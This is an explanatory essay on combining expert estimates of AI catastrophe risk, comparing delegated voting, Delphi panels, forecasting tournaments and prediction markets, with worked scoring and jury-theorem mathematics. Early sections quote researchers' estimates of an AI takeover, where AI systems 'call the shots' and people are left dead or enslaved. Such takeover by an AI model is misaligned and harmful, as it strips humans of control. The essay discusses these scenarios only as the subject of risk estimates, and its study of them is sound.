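# Combining expert judgments of AI risk: delegated voting, Delphi panels, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

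## Why AI risk estimates differ, and four ways to combine them

AI risk estimates are the probabilities that researchers, forecasters and company leaders assign to harm from artificial intelligence (AI), up to and including human extinction. The probability of the worst outcomes is usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The estimates differ widely, and a government, company or charity that has to act on them needs a way to combine them into one. Four methods for doing this each have their own research literature. In delegated voting, people can give their vote to someone they trust. In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. A forecasting tournament collects probabilities and scores them once the outcomes are known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the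 price serves as a probability.

### The spread of estimates in late 2026

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A few weeks earlier, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, had told an interviewer that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun gave no number there, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him elsewhere as calling any figure a wild guess and doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". It also lists estimates of 99.99% from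 Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Hinton added that people who give such numbers are reporting a gut feeling.

Part of this gap is disagreement about the same event. In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover of the world science fiction, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system with overwhelming powers can appear all at once. Christiano, by contrast, told the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, is about one in three if developers do not slow down. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, disputes a different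 step. He argues that even a superintelligent machine that wanted control would still have to kill every last human, and says he has never seen a careful account of how it would do so.

The rest of the gap comes from people answering different questions. Some of the people Scribner cites use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. Wells also records Christiano's view that many people would quite likely die, which is a different claim from everyone dying.

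Estimates also differ in their deadlines and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three estimates of extinction risk from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To rank the three by how worried they are, a reader would have to guess what each would say under the others' deadlines and conditions.

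Christiano gave several figures within about a week. He told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him from the Toronto lectures as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI leaves people dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage. The article also quotes him as calling the chance of a takeover "something like a coin flip" if developers build as fast as they can. These estimates can all be correct, but a headline with only one of them would mislead, because the 20% covers a wider event than a takeover and the coin flip assumes a policy that may never come about.

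Estimates vary widely even when a survey asks everyone the same question. In 2023 a large survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The choice of respondents can also change the average a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people arriving at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave an average of 50.5% when asked nearly the same question, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. This comparison is weak evidence about which group is right, because the audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

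Some of the spread in risk estimates probably reflects how far people have followed the argument. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he does not know how much he ought to worry. He describes the debate as having layers: the arguments that first come to mind, the standard replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. He admits that until recently his own doubts never got past the first layer. If many people are in that position, showing them one another's reasons should narrow the spread, and whatever spread remains would be more likely to reflect real disagreement.

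### Three kinds of question

Disputes about AI also differ in whether anyone will find out who was right. For example, the question of whether some model will score above 90% on a named test by next December has a ground truth, a correct answer that doesn't depend on what any group decides. Its resolution, the official finding on how the question turned out, arrives within months, soon enough to reward or embarrass the people who answered.

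Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 has a ground truth too, but it is of little use to anyone who must decide now, because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2101 and nobody would be left to record a "yes". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which was to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting is a poor tactic when the forecast is about everyone dying. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, gives his own estimate of 50%.

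The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Tetlock is now involved in and Harford also describes, is a partial way round this. AI systems forecast disasters of increasing severity, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters are observable and may carry some information about the larger ones. So far the forecasts put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. It is unclear how much a good record on the smaller disasters should count when judging forecasts of the largest, since a forecaster might predict billion-pound losses very well but have no special knowledge of extinction.

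Other disputes are partly about values. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of experts who is responsible for addressing each of 24 AI risks. They defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. Ability and causal influence are matters of fact, at least in principle, but obligation is at least partly a matter of values. Two people who agree on every fact about an AI-assisted cyberattack may still disagree over whether the developer or the user should pay for the damage. The legal scholar Strnad observes in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) that when a question has no correct answer, a group decision at least partly combines preferences rather than information. We can then judge whether the right people took part and whether the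 procedure treated them fairly, but not whether the result was accurate.

### The four procedures

In delegated voting, each member of a group either votes on a question or names someone to vote for them. Proxy voting requires the person named to cast the vote, while liquid democracy lets each delegate pass on all the votes they have received, so one person can end up casting many. A person's weight is the number of votes they finally cast, including their own. The result is a choice between options, without a probability. In 1884 Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed letting parliamentary candidates transfer the votes they had received to one another. In 1969 the economist James Miller suggested that citizens could vote on legislation electronically or appoint a proxy to do so. The procedure does not reward voters for being right. Strnad's analysis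 assumes that all voters want the correct answer, and he acknowledges that this excludes malicious voters.

A Delphi panel works by questionnaire. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, developed it in the 1950s to collect expert estimates about nuclear war. An organiser selects the experts, who submit ratings or probabilities with written reasons. Between rounds, they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. At the end, the organiser reports averages, the remaining disagreement and the arguments behind it. Saeri and colleagues ran three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025, and on average the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Anonymity encourages honesty to some extent, because experts have less reason to follow the crowd or defer to a famous colleague.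 Seeing others' reasons also lets experts correct answers that differed only because they had read a definition differently. But the method doesn't check answers against later outcomes, so an expert who exaggerates faces no penalty.

Participants in a forecasting tournament can be domain experts, members of the public or superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions. They submit probabilities for precisely stated events, and in most tournaments they can update them as news comes in. The organiser combines the answers into one figure per question and scores every participant when the questions resolve. Scoring gives participants a reason to be honest and creates a track record, so later users can give more weight to the people who have done well. On AI extinction, superforecasters have tended to give much lower figures than domain experts, and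 no outcome has yet shown which group is more accurate.

A prediction market combines judgments through trading, so no organiser has to average them. Anyone with money and permission to trade can buy or sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 7 cents, the market's probability is about 7%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 12% expects to gain 5 cents on each contract bought at that price, and buying pushes the price up. People who trade against their own beliefs should expect to lose money, which gives them a reason to trade honestly. Confident traders and rich traders move the price more than others do. Like tournaments, markets depend on questions being resolved, and nobody could collect on a contract that pays if humans go extinct.

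### Scoring a probability

Tournaments and markets both need a way to tell good probabilities from bad ones after the fact. A single forecast is seldom enough to judge by, since a forecast of 70% isn't a mistake just because the event doesn't happen. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

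The most common score for an individual forecast is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, so a forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to look decisive, her expected score rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Any other departure from her true belief also raises it, so she gets the best expected score by reporting her belief honestly.

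A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose that 30% of the events on a list happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Her average Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. Another forecaster gives a quarter of the events a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance, and events happen at those rates. She is equally well calibrated, but her average score is 0.09. The Brier score distinguishes poorly between forecasts of rare events. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, a tiny difference even though one forecast is ten times the other.

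### The jury theorem and its conditions

Voting produces no probabilities to score, so the case for it rests instead on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. When voters choose between two answers, one of them correct, a voter's competence is the probability that they would pick the correct one alone. If everyone's competence is 60%, a majority of three voters is right when all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), for a total of 64.8%. With eleven voters the total is 75.3%, and with 101 it is about 98%. In Strnad's statement of the Condorcet jury theorem, if all voters have the same competence, above one half, and judge independently, then adding voters makes the majority more reliable. As the number of voters grows without limit, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty.

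The theorem also implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. For the question of whether a given AI system will take over the world, there is no record of earlier cases that could show whether experts are right more or less than half the time.

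Independence is the condition most likely to fail. AI researchers read the same papers, and many have worked for the same few companies. Suppose five of the eleven voters take their opinion from the same report, which is right 60% of the time, while the other six judge for themselves. When the report is right, only one of the six needs to agree for the majority to be right, which almost always happens. When the report is wrong, all six must be right, which happens less than 5% of the time. Overall, the group is right 61.6% of the time, barely better than one voter alone.

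*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle nine-tenths of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of human experts. Developers train these models on heavily overlapping text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent judgments would be.

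Discussion among voters can help or hurt, and Strnad cites work by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann on both possibilities. If discussion spreads only one striking piece of information to everyone, that piece drowns out the others. If it spreads everything anyone knows, each voter can decide as well as the whole group could. A Delphi panel tries to spread what its members know by circulating their reasons along with their estimates, though the best reasons may not be the ones that spread.

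### How the pooling rule changes the answer

Delphi panels and tournaments produce many separate estimates, and someone has to choose how to combine them. If five experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%, the mean is the sum of those estimates divided by five, or 12.8%. The median, the middle estimate, is 3%.

A third rule averages odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes 0.111. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives their geometric mean, about 0.032. Converted back into a probability, by dividing it by one plus itself, that is 3.1%. The same five opinions thus yield an answer four times as high under one rule as under the others. The rules also react differently when an expert at one end becomes more extreme:

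| Rule | Original five | Lowest says 0.001% | Highest says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.8% | 12.8% | 20.8% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |

The highest estimates dominate the mean, which barely changes if a sceptic answers one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, so one person who exaggerates has little effect on it, but any knowledge behind an outlying estimate is also lost. Odds pooling responds to extreme estimates in either direction.

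Each rule suits a different view of why the experts disagree. Someone who thinks exactly one of the five has the right probability, and has no idea which, should use the mean. With odds pooling, if all five learn something that doubles each one's odds, the pooled odds double too, so the organiser gets the same result by combining the answers before or after the news. With the mean, pooling first and then doubling the odds gives 22.7%, while doubling first and then pooling gives 18.6%.

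The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows the same effect in real answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 1,321 people who answered the question on extinction or disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Both figures summarize the answers correctly, though the mean is about three times the median. Odds pooling doesn't resolve the difference, because a single answer of 0% makes the pooled figure 0% and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. When a survey contains both, the rule gives no result until someone decides how to treat those answers.

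## Theory: when delegated votes concentrate in few hands

The organiser of a Delphi panel or forecasting tournament decides how much each answer counts, whereas in delegated voting this depends on which delegates the voters choose, and no one has to check how many votes each delegate ends up with. People who know little can hand their votes to people who know more, which should improve the group's decision. But if many of them choose the same few delegates, the outcome rests on a handful of judgments, and the group loses the accuracy that the jury theorem attributes to large numbers of independent voters. Since 2018, researchers have proved a series of results about which effect is stronger, and the answer depends mostly on how voters choose their delegates.

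### A model of delegation

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether any way of delegating votes is sure to be at least as accurate as direct voting, and sometimes more accurate. In their model, *n* voters of varying competence choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter knows some of the others and may delegate only to those whose competence exceeds her own by more than a fixed margin, α. They may delegate in turn. Since competence rises at every step, delegations can never form a loop. Each chain ends with a voter who casts all the votes that have reached her, and the weighted majority decides the outcome.

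*Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021), a longer journal version of the same work, gives an example in which voters approve only people who are more accurate than they are by a margin of 15 percentage points. Alice is right 60% of the time. She knows Bob (80%), Carla (90%), Dean (50%) and Evelyn (70%), and she approves Bob and Carla. Evelyn is more accurate than Alice, but by only 10 points.

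The assumption that people delegate only to more competent voters favors delegation, since real voters sometimes trust the wrong person. Kahng and colleagues chose it deliberately, because a negative result is stronger if it holds even under that assumption.

A local rule determines whether each voter delegates, and to whom, based only on whom she knows and which of those people she approves. Delegating to a random approved acquaintance is a local rule, and so is never delegating, which is direct voting. A rule that depends on how many votes a delegate has already collected is not local, because a voter would have to know what people elsewhere in the network had done.

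The gain of a rule on a given network is the probability that the group is right under the rule minus the probability that it is right under direct voting:

gain = P(right with delegation) − P(right with direct voting)

Kahng and colleagues ask for two properties. A rule has "positive gain" if there is some fixed amount, say one percentage point, such that for every large enough *n* the rule gains at least that much on at least one network of *n* voters. This is easy to satisfy. Suppose half the voters are right 40% of the time, the other half are right 60% of the time, and each weaker voter knows a different stronger voter. Direct voting is then no better than a coin toss. If all the weaker voters delegate to the stronger voters they know, every vote is cast by someone who is right 60% of the time, and the group's chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

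A rule "does no harm" if its largest possible loss across all networks of a given size approaches zero as the group grows. The rule may still do badly in small groups.

The theorem is that no local rule has both properties, whatever the margin.

### The star example

Kahng and colleagues show how delegation can go wrong in a star-shaped network. The voter at the centre has a competence of 4/5. The others, called leaves, have a competence of 2/3 and know only the centre. With a margin of 1/10, every leaf approves the centre. If they all delegate, the centre casts every vote and the group is right 80% of the time, however many leaves there are.

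Under direct voting, the group becomes more accurate as it grows. With eleven voters, six correct votes win. If the centre is right, at least five of the ten leaves must also be right, which happens 92.3% of the time. If the centre is wrong, at least six leaves must be right, which happens 78.7% of the time. The group is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 0.923 + 0.2 × 0.787, or 89.6%. With 101 voters, the probability rises to 99.98%. Full delegation lowers this probability by about 10 percentage points with eleven voters and 20 with 101, even though every voter who delegates chooses someone better informed.

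Most of the damage comes before the centre has a majority. With eleven voters, accuracy falls like this as more leaves delegate:

| Leaves that delegate | Centre's weight | Group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 89.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 87.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 84.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 81.6% |
| 5 or more | 6 or more | 80.0% |

One delegation does no harm, and the reason lies in how much weight the centre's better judgment deserves. Suppose that the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. A vote from someone with competence *p* multiplies the odds on the answer she picks by *p*/(1 − *p*). For the centre that factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and for a leaf it is 2. When voters judge independently, the factors multiply, so their logarithms add up. The most accurate way to count votes is therefore to give each voter the weight

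*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

which Strnad credits to a 1982 result by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush. The centre's weight is ln 4, about 1.386, and a leaf's is ln 2, about 0.693. The centre deserves exactly as much weight as two leaves, and two leaves who disagree with it cancel it out. When one leaf delegates, the centre has exactly that weight. The group loses one independent judgment and makes up for it by weighing the rest better. Every further delegation gives the centre more than it has earned.

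The formula allows less inequality in voting weight than one might expect. A voter who is right 99% of the time gets a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6, less than seven times the weight of a leaf. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the group does best by counting her vote for the other side.

### Why cleverer local rules also fail

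A voter at a leaf of the star could avoid the problem by not delegating whenever she approves only one person. The theorem shows that no rule using only local information, including this one, solves the problem in general.

The proof first shows that a rule with positive gain must sometimes delegate, because a rule that never delegates is the same as direct voting. So for some numbers *m* and *k*, a voter who has *m* acquaintances and approves *k* of them must delegate with a probability ρ greater than zero. Kahng and colleagues build a network in which a very large number of voters are in this situation and all approve the same *k* people. None of these voters can tell that the others are in the same position. About a share ρ of them delegate, and all their votes go to those *k* people.

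The rest of the network consists of voters who know nobody. Kahng and colleagues set these voters' competence so that direct voting almost certainly produces a narrow majority for the correct answer. Losing the delegated votes would overturn that majority, so the group is wrong if all *k* centres are wrong. If each centre has competence *p*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and adding voters does not reduce it.

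The size of the loss depends on *k*. For a required margin of 0.1, the construction uses centres that are right 77.5% of the time, and the loss approaches 22.5% with one centre, 5.1% with two and 1.1% with three. The guarantee always fails, but in this construction the loss shrinks quickly when voters divide their trust among even a few people who judge independently. Kahng and colleagues add that letting voters see which of their approved acquaintances is the most competent would not restore the guarantee, because all the centres are equally competent.

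This is a worst-case theorem: for every local rule that ever helps, there is some network on which it does badly. The theorem does not show how common such networks are, and Kahng and colleagues left the question of typical networks to later work.

### Caps and multiple delegates

One way to keep a few people from collecting too many votes is to cap the number anyone may hold. Kahng and colleagues analyse a procedure called Greedy Cap, in which a central algorithm finds the voter whom the most others approve, lets some of those others delegate to her up to the cap, sets her and her delegators aside, and repeats with the remaining voters. Nobody passes on votes they receive, so no chains of delegation form.

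A cap alone is not enough to prevent harm. Suppose that among 101 voters, 50 are always right and 49 always wrong. The outcome depends on the remaining two, whose competences are 1/3 and 2/3. If both vote, the group is right unless both are wrong, so it is right 7/9 of the time. If the weaker one delegates to the stronger, the group is right 2/3 of the time. No cap of two or more prevents this loss of 1/9, and it remains in larger groups of the same kind. Kahng and colleagues therefore also assume that nobody is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. They then prove that Greedy Cap has positive gain and does no harm, provided that the cap grows with the group but more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters. That square root grows very slowly, from about 2.6 for a thousand voters to 3.7 for a million.

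Greedy Cap needs a central authority that knows who approves whom and can refuse delegations. This requirement is hard to meet in a dispute over AI risk, and an organiser who already knew which experts were better informed could give them more weight directly. A simple cap on the votes anyone may hold doesn't require this knowledge, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Paul Gölz and the same three authors proposed a milder remedy in 2018. Each voter names several people she would accept as delegates, and an algorithm picks one of them to keep the largest weight any delegate holds as small as possible. They modelled voters who tend to choose delegates who are already popular. Kahng and colleagues summarise the result as a doubly exponential gap, with the expected largest weight much higher when voters name one delegate than when they name several. A gap of this kind separates a million from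 the logarithm of its logarithm, about 2.6. Gölz and his co-authors did not assume that a correct answer exists and did not measure accuracy. Their proposal spreads power, but whether it also improves decisions depends on who the second-choice delegates are.

### Is it always better to delegate to the better informed?

*A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2019) questions the assumption that people delegate their votes to more competent voters. A voter who is right 10% of the time is usually sure of the wrong answer, so someone who is right 70% of the time looks badly misinformed to her, and she is unlikely to delegate to that person. In the paper's version of the model, voters who are right more than half the time delegate only to people who are better informed, and voters who are right less than half the time delegate only to people who are worse informed.

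Caragiannis and Micha then consider a network with one guru, a set of followers who know only the guru, and isolated voters who know nobody. Whether the group does better when every follower delegates or when none does depends on the isolated voters, whom the followers cannot see. If a rule has followers mostly keep their votes, Caragiannis and Micha divide the isolated voters so evenly that one wrong follower is enough to make the group choose wrongly, and full delegation would have been better. If the rule has followers mostly delegate, a different division makes direct voting almost certain to succeed, while under delegation the result depends on the guru alone. For every local rule, there is a case where the group's chance of deciding correctly is almost ½ − α lower than under the better of full delegation and direct voting. With a margin α of 0.1, that is nearly 40 percentage points.

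Their second result is that delegating to someone less informed can help. In an example with five voters, one is always right, and the others are right 50%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. Direct voting succeeds 79.5% of the time. If the last two voters both delegate to the 70% voter, that person holds three of the five votes and the group's accuracy falls to 70%. If the 60% voter instead delegates to the first 50% voter, who is less informed, while the last voter still delegates to the 70% voter, two people hold two votes each. Either of them can form a majority with the voter who is always right, so the group fails only when both are wrong, and its accuracy is 85%. In this example, an even spread of votes mattered more than the quality of each delegate.

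Caragiannis and Micha also prove that finding the best pattern of delegations is NP-hard, even for a planner who knows the whole network and everyone's competence. It remains NP-hard if the planner accepts a success probability up to 1/16 below the best possible. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). They ask why voters acting separately should find good delegations when a planner with full information would struggle to.

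Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that these problems don't matter much in practice. They argue that people choose delegates because they trust them, usually long before they have any view on the question at hand. In their example, a computer science undergraduate who is right 10% of the time on a mathematical question would still delegate to a professor who is right 90% of the time, because she knows who the professor is. They estimate that in a mature system about 90% of votes would be delegated and about 99% of delegations would not fit Caragiannis and Micha's version of the model. Both figures are their own rough extrapolations from one political party's data. On the planner's problem, they point out that delegation is worthwhile if it does better than the system it replaces, even if it is not optimal.

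The point about optimality is sound, since a group that would be right 97% of the time under the best delegations may be content with 95%. The argument from trust has a weakness that Butterworth and Booth partly concede. They accept that charlatans may attract votes in a new system, but expect voters to find them out by comparing past votes with outcomes. That works only when there are outcomes to compare, and no record of past outcomes will ever distinguish experts from charlatans on whether AI will cause human extinction. Butterworth and Booth also rely on caps to restore the conditions of the jury theorem, but a cap only spreads weight and doesn't make voters competent or independent. Nor does their reply answer the theorem of Kahng and colleagues, which already assumes that every voter delegates to someone more competent.

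### Three random models of delegation

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct answer, using a probabilistic model instead of the worst case. Procaccia, who helped prove the original theorem, is a co-author. In the model, each voter's competence is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and voters may delegate to anyone, not just to acquaintances in a network. One function gives the probability that a voter delegates, based on her own competence. Another gives how strongly she favors each possible delegate, based on both their competences.

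They study three versions:

- In upward delegation, every voter delegates with the same probability and picks at random among all those who are more competent than she is.
- In confidence-based delegation, less competent voters are more likely to delegate, but they pick anyone at random. The people who keep their votes are then better informed on average, even though nobody knows anything about anyone else.
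- In general continuous delegation, every voter delegates with the same probability and may pick anyone, but more competent people are more likely to be picked.

In all three, Berinsky and colleagues prove that delegation almost surely does no harm in large groups and that in some it turns a likely failure into a likely success. The proofs require that delegation raise the average competence behind each vote by a fixed amount, and that the largest weight's share of all votes shrink toward zero as the group grows.

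If nobody holds more than *W* of the *n* votes, the standard deviation of the share of correct votes is at most ½√(*W*/*n*). With a million votes and a largest weight of 100, chance moves the result by about half a percentage point, which even a modest rise in average competence can outweigh. If one person may hold 250,000 of the million votes, the bound is 25 percentage points, and luck can easily decide the outcome. So as long as delegation reliably raises competence, the cap can be much looser than the one in Greedy Cap.

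The largest weight stays small in the confidence-based and general models because long chains of delegation are exponentially rare. If half the voters delegate, an average voter receives half a vote directly, the people who delegate to her receive half a vote each on average, and so on. Including her own vote, her total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. The largest weight grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of voters, which only doubles when that number rises from a thousand to a million. More competent people attract more votes in the general model, but the model sets a fixed limit on how much more likely one person is to be chosen than another.

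Upward delegation concentrates votes more, because every chain of delegation leads towards the most competent voters. Berinsky and colleagues analyse it by adding voters one at a time, from most to least competent. Each new voter either keeps her vote and starts a new bloc, or delegates to a random earlier voter and joins that voter's bloc. The probability of joining a bloc is proportional to its size, so large blocs grow faster. But the largest bloc stays below *n* raised to some power less than one, where *n* is the number of voters, so its share of the votes approaches zero as *n* grows.

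A group may have to be very large before the theorem's limit is a good guide. A formula in their proof gives the expected weight of the most competent voter, which is roughly the number of voters raised to the power of the delegation rate. If half the voters delegate, she can expect about 36 votes out of 1,000 (3.6%) and about 1,130 out of a million (0.1%). At the 90% rate that Butterworth and Booth consider normal for a mature system, she can expect about 520 votes out of 1,000 and 261,000 out of a million. In a group of a thousand experts, upward delegation at that rate would come close to rule by one person, and the theorem about the limit would not prevent this.

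Berinsky and colleagues say they also assume that a correct answer exists, that nobody votes or delegates strategically, and that voters judge independently, which they call unrealistic. In their experiments, stronger participants delegated less and attracted more votes, which fits the confidence-based and general models better than upward delegation. The mathematics also includes the assumption that a delegate's attractiveness depends on competence alone, so a person who already has a hundred votes is no more likely to get the next one than an equally competent person who has none.

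### When voters can see who is popular

Many delegation platforms show everyone's delegations as they happen. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, simulated the effect of this if voters are drawn to popular delegates. Voters arrive one after another. Each has some initial inclination towards each possible delegate, which is multiplied by (1 + *c*)^*h*, where *c* is the number of delegations that person has already received and *h* is the strength of herding. With *h* = 0, popularity has no effect, which represents a system that keeps delegations secret until voting closes. A delegate with nine delegations is ten times as attractive as she would be with none if *h* = 1, and about 32 times as attractive if *h* = 1.5.

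This removes the limit on attractiveness that the proofs of Berinsky and colleagues depend on. In 15 runs of a simulation with 150 voters who could pass votes on, almost all voting power ended up with one delegate when delegations were visible. When delegations were secret, the largest share was about 24%, and power was spread as if ten delegates had held equal shares.

Li and Pournaras also ran simulations on survey data from 222 people who had voted on which local projects to fund in the Swiss town of Aarau. The simulations ranked these voters on an index of local political engagement and confidence. The bottom half delegated their votes to the top tenth, who could not pass votes on. The most popular delegate received 14% of delegations under secrecy, 64% with *h* = 1.5 and 94% with *h* = 3. Which delegate dominated depended partly on who happened to arrive first.

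These simulations show that the largest weight does not always vanish under delegation. They do not show how much concentration to expect in practice, because nobody has measured *h* for delegated votes. Li and Pournaras report that *h* lies between about 0 and 1.5 in comparable online networks, and that it was below 1 in 70% of the 47 social networks in one study. They describe the near-total concentration in their 150-voter model as typical of *h* well above 1, where delegates attract new votes more than in proportion to the votes they already have. Under weaker herding, power still concentrates, but less completely.

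A dominant delegate can also fail to vote. Li and Pournaras removed the 30% of delegates who held the most votes in the Aarau simulations. When each voter had named only one delegate, this eliminated 30% of all votes under secrecy and 51% with *h* = 1.5. They propose that voters rank several delegates and also submit their own ballot, to be counted if all of those delegates fail to vote. If every delegating voter does this, only the missing delegates' own ballots are lost, which are 2.7% of all votes.

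They also propose encrypting delegations until the vote closes. This stops herding within a single vote, but the delegations become public afterwards, so voters in the next round know who was popular in the last one. Encryption helps even less when people are already famous outside the platform. AI researchers, for example, would expect Geoffrey Hinton to be a popular choice even without seeing a running tally.

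### Casting only part of a vote

Strnad suggests a way to use differences in competence without handing votes to anyone. Abstaining already works as a kind of delegation, because it leaves the decision to the remaining voters in proportion to the votes they cast. If each person has many votes and may cast only some of them, they can choose their own weight.

Suppose everyone in the star example receives 100 votes and the group agrees that each voter will cast ten votes per unit of log-odds. A leaf casts 10 × ln 2, or about 7 votes, and the centre casts about 14. A voter who does no better than a coin toss casts none, and one who is right 99% of the time casts about 46. The votes are then proportional to the optimal weights. Strnad proves that this voting rule maximises the group's accuracy when voters judge independently, as long as everyone has enough votes for the agreed scale.

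Abstaining well takes less information than delegating well, because a voter only has to know how good her own judgment is, not how good other people's is. Nobody can collect votes from others, so there are no popular delegates for voters to herd toward.

The method requires people to know their own accuracy precisely and report it honestly. Strnad assumes they do both, but neither assumption is safe for AI risk. Under the formula, a voter who considers herself 99.99% reliable casts about 23 times as many votes as one who considers herself 60% reliable. If the confident voter is wrong about her reliability, the method amplifies her mistake, and a voter who wants to win can claim near-certainty. With delegation, an overconfident person at least has to persuade others before she gains any extra weight.

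### When experts share their sources

All these comparisons assume that direct voters judge independently, and delegation in the star example replaces their separate judgments with the centre's. Suppose instead that the 100 leaves of the larger star have all read the same report and vote as it suggests, and that the report is right two-thirds of the time. Direct voting is then also right two-thirds of the time, because the leaves always outvote the centre. Full delegation is still right 80% of the time, so it is now the better choice. A group loses less by relying on a few members when its members are less independent to begin with.

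Strnad therefore tests voting methods both with independent judgments and with judgments that may depend on each other in any pattern. In his example, 3,000 voters are each right 52.5% of the time, and one better-informed voter is right 73.1% of the time. If all of them judge independently and vote with the optimal weights, the group is right 99.7% of the time. If the 3,000 all took their view from a single online post, they amount to one voter who is right 52.5% of the time, and the group should follow the better-informed voter. If the group keeps the old weights, under which eleven of the 3,000 voting together can outvote the better-informed voter, the 3,000 win every time and accuracy drops to 52.5%.

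The solution in principle is to weight pieces of information instead of people. Each independent piece gets the log-odds weight that matches its own reliability, however many voters rely on it. In Strnad's example, each of the three thousand would get one three-thousandth of the weight that the post deserves. For a panel of AI experts, somebody would have to work out which experiments, papers and conversations each opinion was based on and how far those overlapped, because a hundred experts who have read the same paper look like a hundred separate opinions. The same problem is easier to see in a large bloc of delegated votes, because anyone who can see the delegations can count how many votes rest on one person's judgment.

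### When there is no correct answer to find

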